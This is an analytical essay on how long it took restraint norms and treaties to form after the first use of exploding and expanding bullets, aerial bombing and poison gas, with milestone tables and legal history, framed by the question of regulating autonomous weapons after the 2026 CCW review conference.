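# How quickly norms of restraint formed after the first use of new weapons, and what that implies for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

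## How to date a weapon's first use and the arrival of a norm

The Greeks and Romans forbade poisoned arms, and the Hindu Laws of Manu forbade burning arrows as well, according to the foreword of GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from a mine-clearance centre in Geneva. Modern weapons treaties began in 1868, when states meeting in St Petersburg renounced small exploding projectiles. Since then governments have agreed rules on expanding bullets, poison gas, germ weapons, landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions. Some of these rules came before the weapon was first used in war, and others came generations later.

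Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them, have made the speed at which restraint forms a practical question. No treaty deals with them specifically. We can judge whether the world is late or early in regulating them only by comparison with older cases, and the answer depends heavily on what we count as a weapon's first use and as the arrival of a norm.

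### Norms, taboos and law

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Advice about which shell suits which target is not a norm in this sense, because people don't disapprove of a gunner who ignores it. A restraint norm is a shared expectation that armies should not use a certain weapon, or should use it only within limits. It is a taboo when most governments see the weapon's use as unthinkable, not merely unwise.

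Researchers cannot observe expectations directly, so they look for signs of them in what governments say. In the 1990s the United States repeatedly explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink treat these explanations as evidence of a norm against mines, because without one the United States would have had nothing to justify. They also distinguish a norm's existence from compliance with it. This is sensible because a norm can exist for years before armies change their behaviour, and armies may avoid a weapon for other reasons, such as poor performance or fear of retaliation in kind.

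Restraint norms take several forms, of which the most visible is a treaty. Negotiators first adopt a treaty by agreeing on its text. It becomes binding when it enters into force, usually some months after a set number of states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that have ratified it.

Customary law has no text to sign. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, describes it as prolonged state practice together with expressions of belief that the law requires the practice. Several great powers declined to ratify some early twentieth-century weapons treaties, but according to *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*, a chapter of an online disarmament course, the provisions gradually became custom that binds those powers too.

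A voluntary pledge is weaker than a treaty. In 1964 China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it could withdraw that promise at any time without breaking any treaty. A mere habit of non-use is weaker still on paper, yet the most famous restraint is of this kind. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although no treaty expressly forbade their use until 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

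### Two principles that cover every weapon

Two general legal principles apply to every new weapon without states having to consent again each time, which Watts calls a form of standing consent. The first forbids weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and it mainly protects soldiers. The second forbids weapons that are by nature indiscriminate, meaning that an army cannot direct them at military targets without also striking civilians. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* lists both as customary rules, numbers 70 and 71 in a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also check every new weapon against the law before they adopt it.

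These principles are too vague to settle whether a new weapon is lawful, which is why there is an interval to measure between its first use and the arrival of a norm. Watts traces the early wordings of the first principle. A declaration of 1874 used the phrase "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which suggests that the designer must have intended it. The English version of the 1899 Hague rules has "of a nature to cause", which reads more like a statement about effects. At a conference in Lucerne in 1974, some experts objected to the whole phrase because all suffering in war is unnecessary. The International Court of Justice applied both principles to nuclear weapons in 1996, but could not decide whether their use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Since the principles did not settle that question, they were unlikely to settle an argument about a new kind of shell.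 Campaigners and quite a few governments have therefore wanted rules that name the weapon.

### The CCW and the consensus rule

The usual forum for seeking such a rule is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the 1970s, neutral and non-aligned states led by Sweden wanted the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions to ban particular weapons. The major powers refused, so the matter went to separate talks, where negotiators adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980. It entered into force in 1983.

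*The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes a framework convention that holds the general provisions, with the prohibitions in separate protocols that each cover one kind of weapon. States can add protocols and choose which ones to join. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers (1995), and explosives left behind by war. In July 2024 the convention had 127 parties, and the protocol on leftover explosives had 98.

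In principle, states can regulate a new weapon by adding a protocol, but under the consensus rule any one state can block the decision. Before the Second World War, states mostly made the laws of war by majority, and a great power that disliked the result stayed out. Since then, as Prizeman (2026) points out in a paper for the UN disarmament office, consensus has become the custom in UN disarmament talks, whatever a body's formal voting rules. Consensus makes states that own a weapon more likely to attend, because nobody can outvote them, and a ban does less good if none of those states are party to it.

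At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, a proposal with majority support was weakened in negotiation. The convention had 128 parties by then, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is openly sympathetic to the treaty side, follows the wording through the last days of the meeting, which were partly held behind closed doors. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term nobody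 could quite explain, and overnight that became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone.

In the end, the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

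A state can also use the consensus rule before substantive discussion begins. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers' participation, so the parties met informally. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, considered this a regular tactic against civil-society groups.

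States can get around the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating outside it. When that rule blocked a total ban on anti-personnel landmines in the mid-1990s, Canada started separate negotiations for the states that wanted one, and they had a treaty by 1997.

### How norms emerge and spread

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life of a norm in three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, people with strong convictions, persuade a number of governments to adopt a new standard. Their model is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who resolved to protect the wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859. In the second stage, the cascade, other governments follow quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to conform and be well regarded. In the third, which is roughly where a taboo belongs, governments take the norm for granted and stop debating it. In the evidence they reviewed, the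 tipping point between the first and second stages rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then spread to some forty-eight more in twenty years. About sixty states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and 122 signed one that December.

The model is limited as a forecasting tool because, as its authors admit, they have no theory of why norms tip, and many norms never do. They add that some states count for more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For weapons norms, these are mostly the states that make and use the weapons, so a count of supporters can make a norm look stronger than it is.

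Advocates of a new norm also seldom start from nothing. The political scientist Richard Price uses the term "grafting" for winning support for a new rule by linking the weapon to one already condemned. His main example is gas, which opponents tied to poison, a weapon that law and custom had long rejected. A resemblance isn't enough by itself, because advocates have to persuade others to accept the comparison and the weapon's defenders can contest it.

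### The milestones

If a norm grows in this gradual way, no single day marks its arrival, and a comparison between weapons needs several dates for each.

Two of the dates concern the weapon. First use is the first recorded use in war, and large-scale use is the first use on a scale that other states and the public noticed. For the atomic bomb, both dates fall in August 1945. The dates for gas differ because armies had tried irritant gases in small quantities in the months before the large chlorine attack of April 1915. Even the date of first use is uncertain for malicious software, because attackers have good reason to hide their attacks.

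The next possible starting point is the start of a campaign, when organised groups begin to press for a rule. Counting from this date can greatly change a weapon's place in the ranking. The ban on landmines looks very quick if counted from the start of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, because the treaty followed five years later. It looks very slow if counted from first use, because armies had been laying mines for generations by then.

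The first rule is the earliest agreed text that limits the weapon specifically. A full ban forbids states to make, keep, transfer or use the weapon. Both have a date of adoption and a later date of entry into force, and the gap varies. It ran from May 2008 to August 2010 for the treaty against cluster munitions, and from July 2017 to January 2021 for the one against nuclear weapons. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests had still not entered into force in 2023, because it needs ratification by 44 nuclear-capable states. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that entry into force may serve as a proxy for the critical mass at which a norm exists. This proxy is convenient but rough, since each treaty sets its own threshold. The nuclear ban entered into force after fifty ratifications, none of them from a state with nuclear weapons.

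Actual compliance is harder to date than the other milestones because no signed document marks when armies begin to obey a norm. The best available evidence is usually a war in which a state had the weapon and a motive to use it but refrained.

For weapons that no treaty covers, the interval is known only to be at least as long as the time since first use. Leaving these weapons out of an average makes restraint seem to develop faster than it does, because the average then includes only weapons that states did regulate.

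Poison gas shows how much the choice of date matters. At The Hague in 1899, states renounced projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases. The chlorine attack at Ypres followed in 1915. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war more widely, but states could still produce it, stockpile it, and use it against an enemy who had used it first. The Chemical Weapons Convention later banned all of these as well. Negotiators adopted its text in September 1992 and states began to sign it in January 1993, so many accounts date it to 1993.

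| Milestone for gas | Year | Distance from large-scale use (1915) |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 1899 | 16 years before |
| Wider ban on use, adopted | 1925 | 10 years after |
| Full ban, adopted | 1992 | 77 years after |
| Full ban, open for signature | 1993 | 78 years after |
| Full ban, in force | 1997 | 82 years after |

Each row is a defensible answer to how long it took to restrain gas. Someone who thinks early bans are futile will point to 1899, and someone who thinks horror leads quickly to restraint will point to the ten years between Ypres and Geneva. Measuring compliance would give another answer, since Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. When comparing weapons, large-scale use and the adoption of a text are the easiest events to date because both leave a public record.

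### Before use, during early use, after wide use

The same dates also show when in a weapon's history regulation came. Neil Renic, a researcher on the ethics and regulation of war, distinguishes three stages, according to an Oxford University seminar notice. Regulation can come before anyone has used the weapon in battle (*ex ante*), while the weapon is new and in use but not widely (*in media res*), or after armies have used it widely for a sustained period (*post facto*). A weapon can be regulated at more than one stage, as gas was by the declaration of 1899, before use, and the protocol of 1925, after wide use. The middle stage is the least clearly defined, since "widely" has no agreed measure.

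David Collingridge observed in 1980 that early in a technology's development, when control is still feasible, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are plain, control has become difficult and slow. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 blog post, Renic responded to this dilemma by arguing that the best moment for control is a short "viability window", when a battle-ready version of the weapon seems imminent but nobody has used it yet, because the danger is then no longer speculative and no army yet depends on the weapon. This argument rests almost entirely on one case, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and Renic conceded that lasers are an imperfect analogy for autonomous weapons, which do not wound people in any new way.

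## Exploding bullets and bombing from the air

Renic's case for regulating a weapon before anyone has used it rests on a ban from 1995, but governments had tried this much earlier. They regulated exploding bullets in 1868 and, alongside a declaration on gas, bombs dropped from balloons in 1899. The rule on bullets held, and states soon extended it to a second kind of bullet. The rule on balloons lapsed after five years. Governments did not formally agree on a set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, long after air forces had wrecked cities across Europe and Asia.

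### The exploding bullet

Hunters had fired exploding bullets at big game since the 1820s. In 1863 the Russian army introduced a military version that exploded only when it hit something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria developed their own. In 1867 the Russians altered theirs so that it also exploded in soft targets, including horses and men. The Russian government did not want to use such a bullet or let another country take advantage of it, so it proposed an international ban, according to Red Cross notes on the treaty copied on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu (*St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*).

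Tsar Alexander II sent out the proposal in May 1868. Prussia wanted to examine other weapons as well, possibly to block the proposal. Britain had a small army and a lot of industry, so it feared any general limit on military invention and agreed to discuss only exploding bullets. Russia wanted to keep the bullet for use against wagons, but no one could expect a soldier in battle to save special cartridges for the right target, so the delegates banned it outright. They limited the ban to projectiles under 400 grams so that it would cover bullets but not artillery shells.

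The resulting treaty, the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* in the ICRC's database, states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling men is enough to do this. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond this aim. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of the fight, and an explosion inside the wound adds only burns and torn flesh.

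The promise applied only in wars among the parties, and it lapsed once a state outside the treaty joined either side. Britain had insisted on this reciprocity, which left it free to use exploding bullets in its colonial wars. The parties also agreed to return to the subject when scientific advances improved troops' weapons, and they did so thirty-one years later.

### The dum-dum

In the 1890s European armies adopted small, fast bullets with a hard metal jacket, which tended to pass cleanly through the body. British veterans of the 1895 Chitral campaign, on India's north-west frontier, complained that these bullets did not stop a determined attacker. In response, the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made a jacketed bullet with an exposed lead tip that spread on impact. British troops used expanding bullets on the frontier and in Sudan in 1898. Finabel (2026), a centre for cooperation between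 European armies, cites reports of large, jagged wounds with heavy bone damage.

The soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also expanded in the body. At an 1874 conference in Brussels, Sweden proposed adding them to the 1868 ban. The Prussian delegate replied that most continental armies used them and that replacing them would cost too much. By 1899 those armies had replaced them anyway. Only Britain now used the new expanding ammunition, so a ban required the other delegations to give up almost nothing.

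The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the issue of expanding bullets at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Major General Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, argued that a "civilized" soldier would lie down once wounded and wait for a stretcher, but a "savage" would keep coming. A Russian delegate called this contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that nobody had shown the British dum-dum bullet to be needlessly cruel. His objection had merit, because the best-known evidence came from a surgeon at Tübingen, Paul von Bruns, who had fired soft-nosed Mauser bullets, which were quite unlike the dum-dum, into animal carcasses. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban on bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body".

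The 1868 declaration strengthened the case against the dum-dum bullet. In 1898 the British government told Parliament that the dum-dum broke no rule because it did not explode, but it found the charge of ignoring the declaration's spirit much harder to answer. At The Hague, the president of the commission examining the bullets pointed out that the proposed wording resembled language Britain had already accepted at St Petersburg. This is what Price calls grafting, and the link was unusually easy to make because both weapons were bullets that caused larger wounds than necessary.

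The 1899 declaration, like its predecessor, bound its parties only in wars with each other, so Britain could have signed it and kept using the bullet in Sudan. Ardagh's colonial argument therefore did not quite fit the treaty, as he admitted. He wrote that he would have accepted the rule if he had not doubted that the current English bullet was adequate "for even civilized warfare". Britain apparently wanted to keep the option of using expanding bullets in a European war.

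Britain gave up the dum-dum bullet anyway. During the Boer War, which began a few months after the conference, the army went back to its ordinary bullet, and hardly any British newspapers defended the dum-dum. Britain joined the declaration in 1907, although its military advisers still worried about meeting an enemy with better "stopping" ammunition. The new Liberal government wanted a reputation for supporting arms control, which the bullet was hurting.

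The rule has since spread well beyond the treaty's parties. *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) treats the ban as customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States disagrees, and its military manual holds that an expanding bullet is unlawful only if its makers designed it to cause superfluous injury. The ban has not had the same effect outside war, and hunters and police forces widely adopted expanding bullets after 1899 (Abbenhuis, 2026, *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*). In both world wars, "dum-dum" served as an accusation against the enemy. A German postcard from about 1916 showed the infamous bullet that Germany's enemies supposedly used. Such accusations are good evidence of a restraint norm, because they work as propaganda only on people who already think the weapon shameful.

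It is less clear whether the ban spared soldiers much suffering. In 1914 a British surgeon, W. F. Stevenson, described how Germany's new pointed bullet, which was legal, tumbled inside the body and caused terrible wounds. Armies had given up one design but could still cause similar wounds in other ways.

### Bombs from balloons

*Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the US Air Force lawyer Ted Richard, describes the failed first attempt to bomb a city from the air. In 1849 the Austrians besieging Venice launched paper balloons carrying explosives. The balloons did minor damage, and some drifted back and blew up over the Austrian lines while the Venetians cheered.

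Fifty years later, balloons still drifted with the wind. At The Hague in 1899, the delegates considered a permanent ban on dropping explosives from them. Crozier, who had defended the dum-dum because there was too little evidence against it, supported a ban because balloons were so inaccurate. The bombs were likely to hit people with no part in the fighting, which would give the attacker no advantage. He also expected balloons to improve, so he proposed limiting the ban to five years, and the conference agreed. Ardagh expected the same improvement but drew the opposite conclusion, because he thought accurate bombing might end a siege quickly and spare civilians from starvation. Britain did not ratify the ban, which expired in September 1905.

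By the second Hague conference, in 1907, engineers had built airships that could steer, and aeroplanes were developing fast. France led in the air, Germany had a sizeable fleet of airships, and Russia was building up its own. Britain and the United States had almost nothing. Britain had refused the ban in 1899, but it was now behind in the air, and airships threatened the security its navy provided. On 30 July the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, therefore told the Commons that Britain would be "glad to support" a new ban (Hansard 1907). In a committee vote a few days later, thirty states supported renewal and five opposed it, including France and Russia, according to the United Press Association's cable report, *The Peace Convention*. Germany made its approval conditional on complete unanimity, which was unlikely.

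The conference adopted a new declaration, to last until the close of a third peace conference. Only 27 of the 44 states signed it, and Britain and the United States, which had the least to give up, were the only great powers to ratify it. The third conference never met. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, the declaration is still formally in force. It has restrained nobody. In 1942 the US War Department announced that it would not observe it. Since 2025 Ukraine has sent balloons with bombs against Russian oil refineries, which the declaration does not forbid because neither country is a party. Richard wants the United States to withdraw formally so that it can use such balloons too.

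At the Hague conference of 1899, Britain's rivals voted to ban a bullet that only Britain used, and at the 1907 conference Britain voted to ban a weapon in which its rivals were ahead. A lead in a weapon can therefore prompt rivals to support a ban and the leaders to oppose it. Which side prevails depends partly on how many states share the lead and partly on how much they think the weapon is worth. In 1899 Britain was almost alone in defending a somewhat better bullet. In 1907 several great powers correctly expected aircraft to matter a great deal.

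Royse (1928) argued in *Aerial Bombardment* that no modern state had ever let others restrict an effective weapon to its own disadvantage, and that the 1899 balloon ban passed because the free balloon was practically worthless for bombing. He put the soft-nosed bullet in the same class. The bombing record so far supports his argument, but the bullet does not fit it well. The British army thought the bullet effective and still had misgivings about losing it in 1907, but Britain gave it up anyway. The loss was small, however, and it is doubtful that concern for its reputation would have persuaded France to scrap its airships.

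### From Tripoli to Additional Protocol I

In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian airman dropped bombs near Tripoli in the first bombing from an aeroplane. Article 25 of the Hague regulations on land warfare already forbade bombarding undefended towns, and in 1907 the delegates had added the words "by any means whatsoever" to cover attack from the air. This helped little. An army on land has no reason to shell an undefended town, because it can walk in. But the distinction between defended and undefended towns loses its meaning when an aeroplane strikes far behind the front, because a garrison or wall doesn't protect the inhabitants from bombs.

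During the First World War, all the main belligerents bombed enemy cities. German raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain, and Allied raids killed 746 German civilians. Governments still felt they had to justify the bombing. When France bombed German factories in 1915, it defended the raid by saying the factories made poison gas.

After the war six states, among them the United States, Britain and France, sent lawyers and military advisers to The Hague to write new rules. Their 1923 drafts dropped the old distinction between defended and undefended towns. They forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives, defined as targets whose destruction would give an obvious military advantage. Japan and the Netherlands had wanted to ban the bombing of towns away from the battlefield, but the American proposal, the most permissive, largely prevailed.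 The drafters were thinking of Europe, although the Royal Air Force had formally begun to police Iraq from the air two months before they met. No government ever ratified the rules.

The League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934 went further and considered abolishing bombers, as US President Herbert Hoover had proposed. Britain, still anxious about its cities and its navy, pressed for a prohibition of its own. The conference rejected Hoover's plan, partly because a state could convert its airliners into bombers. Germany and Italy bombed the Basque town of Guernica in 1937. At the start of the Second World War, governments pledged to avoid civilian targets, but both sides went on to bomb whole cities, mostly with aircraft too inaccurate to hit a single factory.

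Formal agreement on rules for air attacks against targets on land came with Additional Protocol I, which states adopted on 8 June 1977.

### The two intervals

| Weapon and milestone | Year | Distance from first or large-scale use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets: ban | 1868 | 5 years after the Russian army introduced them; before wide use |
| Expanding bullets: ban | 1899 | 1 year after large-scale use in Sudan (1898) |
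| Expanding bullets: Britain accepts the ban | 1907 | 9 years after |
| Bombing: five-year balloon ban | 1899 | 12 years before the first aeroplane bombing (1911) |
| Bombing: draft Hague Rules | 1923 | 12 years after |
| Bombing: Additional Protocol I | 1977 | 66 years after |

The 66 years for bombing would become 128 if counted from the Venetian balloons of 1849, or 62 if counted from the city raids of 1915. Either way, bombing took far longer than bullets, which took one year, or nine if we wait for the state that had the weapon to accept the ban. If anything, the table understates the difference, because the bullet intervals end in a prohibition, whereas the 66 years end in rules on how to use a weapon that remains legal.

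### Did the failed rules help?

Sarah Percy, a scholar of international relations, and Renic argue in *A matter of time*, a 2025 article in *International Affairs*, that lawyers build new law out of old law, so an early rule can be useful long after it has failed. We should therefore judge an early rule both by whether it controlled the weapon and by what later negotiators made of it. Percy and Renic concede that an early rule guarantees nothing, but they think that once a weapon has been brought under the law, it usually stays there.

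The evidence is strong for bullets. The preamble of the 1899 declaration refers to the 1868 declaration, and Britain's opponents cited the older text against Britain during the negotiations. Percy and Renic extend this line of influence to the later ban on weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.

The failed 1923 draft rules on bombing were still cited decades later. The League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in its 1963 ruling on the atomic bombings. The 1977 protocol also has similar wording. The drafts described targets whose "total or partial destruction" would bring an obvious military advantage, and the protocol uses the same four words but requires a "definite" advantage. Both texts forbid attacks meant to terrorise civilians.

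It is much harder to show that any of this made the protocol come sooner. The protocol came fifty-four years after the 1923 drafts, and the worst bombing in history happened in between. The conference that wrote it met after the Vietnam War and included many newly independent states, which may explain its timing better than the drafts do. The argument is also difficult to refute, because an early rule that succeeds counts as worth having, and one that fails may still prove useful in writing a later rule.

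The text that the 1977 protocol most resembles was drafted in 1923, when bombing was already common, so it is not an example of regulation before use. The balloon bans of 1899 and 1907 and the four words added to Article 25 did come before use, but the 1923 text kept neither the ban nor the test of whether a town was undefended. It instead used a test of military objectives, which belligerents had worked out during the First World War to justify their own raids.

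## Chemical weapons

The Hague conference of 1899 adopted declarations on gas, bullets and balloons. Like the balloon ban, the gas declaration restrained no one in the First World War. But governments renewed the rule on gas in 1925, and in the 1990s they extended it to ban owning gas weapons, which they have never done with bombs. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) attributes much of this to the failed 1899 rule. Others think armies simply found gas disappointing and feared retaliation in kind.

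### A ban on a weapon no army had

The declaration's text, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, had two gaps. It covered only projectiles, so an army could release gas in other ways. It also covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, so a shell that also scattered metal fragments was arguably legal. As with the bullet declaration, the promise applied only in wars among the parties and lapsed if a non-party joined in. A party could also withdraw with a year's notice.

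The delegates at the 1899 Hague conference readily agreed to ban gas projectiles. Price (2013) explains in *The World's Red Line*, a magazine article, that they wanted a grand conference to produce some agreements, and that a weapon nobody yet had was easy to give up. Watts notes that the United States stayed out partly because it was uncertain what gas would do and whether armies would need it. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate, remarked that people had always called new weapons barbarous and armies had adopted them anyway.

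Price points out that the gas declaration, unusually, drew no line between soldiers and civilians, so any use of a gas shell between parties was a breach. The later rules on bombing limited what air forces could target but allowed attacks on soldiers. The conference that adopted the gas declaration also banned poison and poisoned weapons in its general regulations on land war. The rule against poison was much older. In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire had agreed at Strasbourg not to use poisoned bullets for the rest of their war.

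### From tear gas to mustard gas

The first gas attacks of the First World War failed, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. French police had used tear-gas grenades to catch a gang of bank robbers, and French troops tried them in August 1914, a few weeks into the war. The gas drifted away in open country, and the troops soon gave up on the grenades. In October the Germans fired 3,000 shells filled with an irritant at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle, to no effect. On 31 January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, but the gas turned to liquid in the cold.

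On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Chlorine reacts with water to form hydrochloric acid, so it burned the soldiers' lungs and eyes. The cloud killed or injured some 6,000 French troops, and the others fled. It also killed or injured many of the Germans who had released it. The rest hesitated to walk into the gas, and the German army failed to exploit the gap in the Allied line.

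When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the Hague declaration covered only gas from projectiles and that this gas had come from cylinders. This reading of the text was correct, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice, which weakened its defence. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men to pieces with artillery. The German army had feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison gas shell, and Scharre and Lamberth think the story may have led Germany to use gas sooner.

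Britain replied with chlorine at Loos a few months later, but the wind dropped and then blew the gas back over the British trenches. Both sides were soon firing gas from artillery and mortars, and neither claimed to be following the Hague rule. Chemists added phosgene, which was 18 times as toxic as chlorine, and mustard gas. By 1918 the warring powers had developed 21 toxic agents and fired about 66 million gas shells. Watts cites estimates that gas affected more than a million soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth put the deaths at about 90,000, less than one per cent of those killed in the war. The share was low because gas killed few soldiers who had protective equipment.

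There is little evidence that the 1899 declaration delayed the use of gas, though some historians still credit it with a delay because both sides held off for a considerable part of the war. France used its grenades within weeks, and the German army tried to use gas in shells in October and January but failed. At most, the declaration may have affected the choice of cylinders at Ypres.

### The Geneva Protocol

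It was not obvious after the war that governments would ban gas again. The soldier-poet Wilfred Owen described a man "guttering, choking, drowning" in it, but other veterans thought it no worse than shells and bayonets. In Erich Maria Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front*, tanks rather than gas embody the horror of war. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been gassed himself, later argued that gas was more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Price takes this disagreement as evidence that the taboo did not come from natural revulsion.

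Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, trace the ban to a chain of partly accidental events. In Britain and the United States, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts. Both exaggerated the danger of gas attacks that an enemy might soon launch. Opponents of gas agreed that the danger was dreadful and concluded that governments should outlaw gas weapons.

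At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. This was roughly how the Hague lawyers would treat bombing a year later. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode the experts and proposed banning all first use of gas. The other delegates accepted because they thought they were only repeating existing rules, namely the 1899 declaration and an article of the Treaty of Versailles that forbade gas to Germany. They also doubted that the ban mattered much, since every army could go on preparing for gas warfare. France never ratified the Washington treaty, so it did not take effect, but governments reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925.

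This is the best evidence for Price's argument. The 1899 declaration allowed the delegates in Washington to present their ban as a reaffirmation. Without it, they would have had to create a rule against the advice of their own experts, soon after a war in which every major army had used gas. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have reached any agreement between the wars without the declaration. Their claim is plausible but untestable, and Hughes himself was ready to accept the experts' weaker rule if he met stiff opposition.

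The protocol forbids "the use in war" of asphyxiating, poisonous and other gases, and adds bacteriological warfare. It covers gas however an army releases it, which closed the gap Germany had exploited, but it did not ban stockpiles. Many major powers attached conditions when they ratified. France declared that the protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. With these reservations, the protocol amounted to a promise among its parties not to use gas first.

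The United States did not join the 1925 Geneva Protocol until 1975. During the Senate's hearings, Senator David Reed complained that the protocol would keep Americans from using gas against "the next savage race" they fought. He said they would have to blow people up or bayonet them instead of blinding them for an hour and disarming them. Ardagh had drawn much the same distinction between civilised and savage enemies when he defended the dum-dum bullet at The Hague.

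### Gas in the 1930s and the Second World War

Italy, a signatory of the Washington treaty, used gas in its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, arguing that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. After invading China in 1937, Japan repeatedly fired gas shells, causing heavy casualties among soldiers and civilians. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. After Ethiopia, some observers expected gas to be routine in the next European war.

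By the outbreak of the Second World War all the major powers had gas. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas alone. Yet the main European belligerents did not use gas on the battlefield, apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland that may have been accidental or unauthorised. Hitler had no scruple about poisoning people. Many of the millions Germany murdered in the Holocaust died in gas chambers, from Zyklon B or carbon monoxide. According to one claim, Hitler ordered a gas attack late in the war and his generals refused. Watts calls the restraint surprising and still unexplained. Most historians combine several explanations and disagree mainly about how much weight to give each.

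The usual explanation for why the two sides did not use gas against each other in the Second World War is fear of retaliation. Each side warned that it would answer gas with gas. Scharre and Lamberth call this "mutual assured suffering", because gas would have made the war more horrible without giving either side much of an advantage. The explanation fits the pattern of use well, since Italy and Japan used gas against opponents that had none. But both sides could also retaliate in the First World War, from the autumn of 1915, and they went on gassing each other for three years. Fear of retaliation also did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities, which was at least as terrible for civilians. Price and Tannenwald therefore ask why governments came to dread retaliation with gas in particular.

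Scharre and Lamberth answer the objection about the First World War by pointing to gas's poor military value. In 1915 nobody knew what gas could do, and generals were desperate for anything that might break the stalemate in the trenches. By 1939 they knew that it would not decide battles against troops with masks. When Britain planned for a German invasion, it intended to use explosives on the landing beaches, where it thought they would work better, and to keep gas for ports where the dockworkers would have no protection.

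This explains the difference between the two wars better than the alternatives do, but it doesn't easily account for the Pacific. Japanese soldiers there fought from caves and tunnels, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the US Army judged gas "the most promising of all weapons" against them, yet the Americans didn't use it. Price and Tannenwald say that there was no threat of retaliation in that theatre. That is somewhat too strong, since Japan had gas shells and was using them in China, though Japan could do little to the United States itself. President Franklin Roosevelt personally loathed gas, and Price wonders whether his successor, Harry Truman, would have used it if the island campaign had lasted another year or two. Germany had also developed nerve agents since 1918, so the experience of the First World War could not have shown that these were useless.

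A third explanation is that armies were not ready to use gas. They had stocks, but gas had never become an ordinary part of their training and planning. Price and Tannenwald accept this and argue that the norm was part of the cause. Officers had little reason to build their plans around a weapon that their governments had renounced and the public detested.

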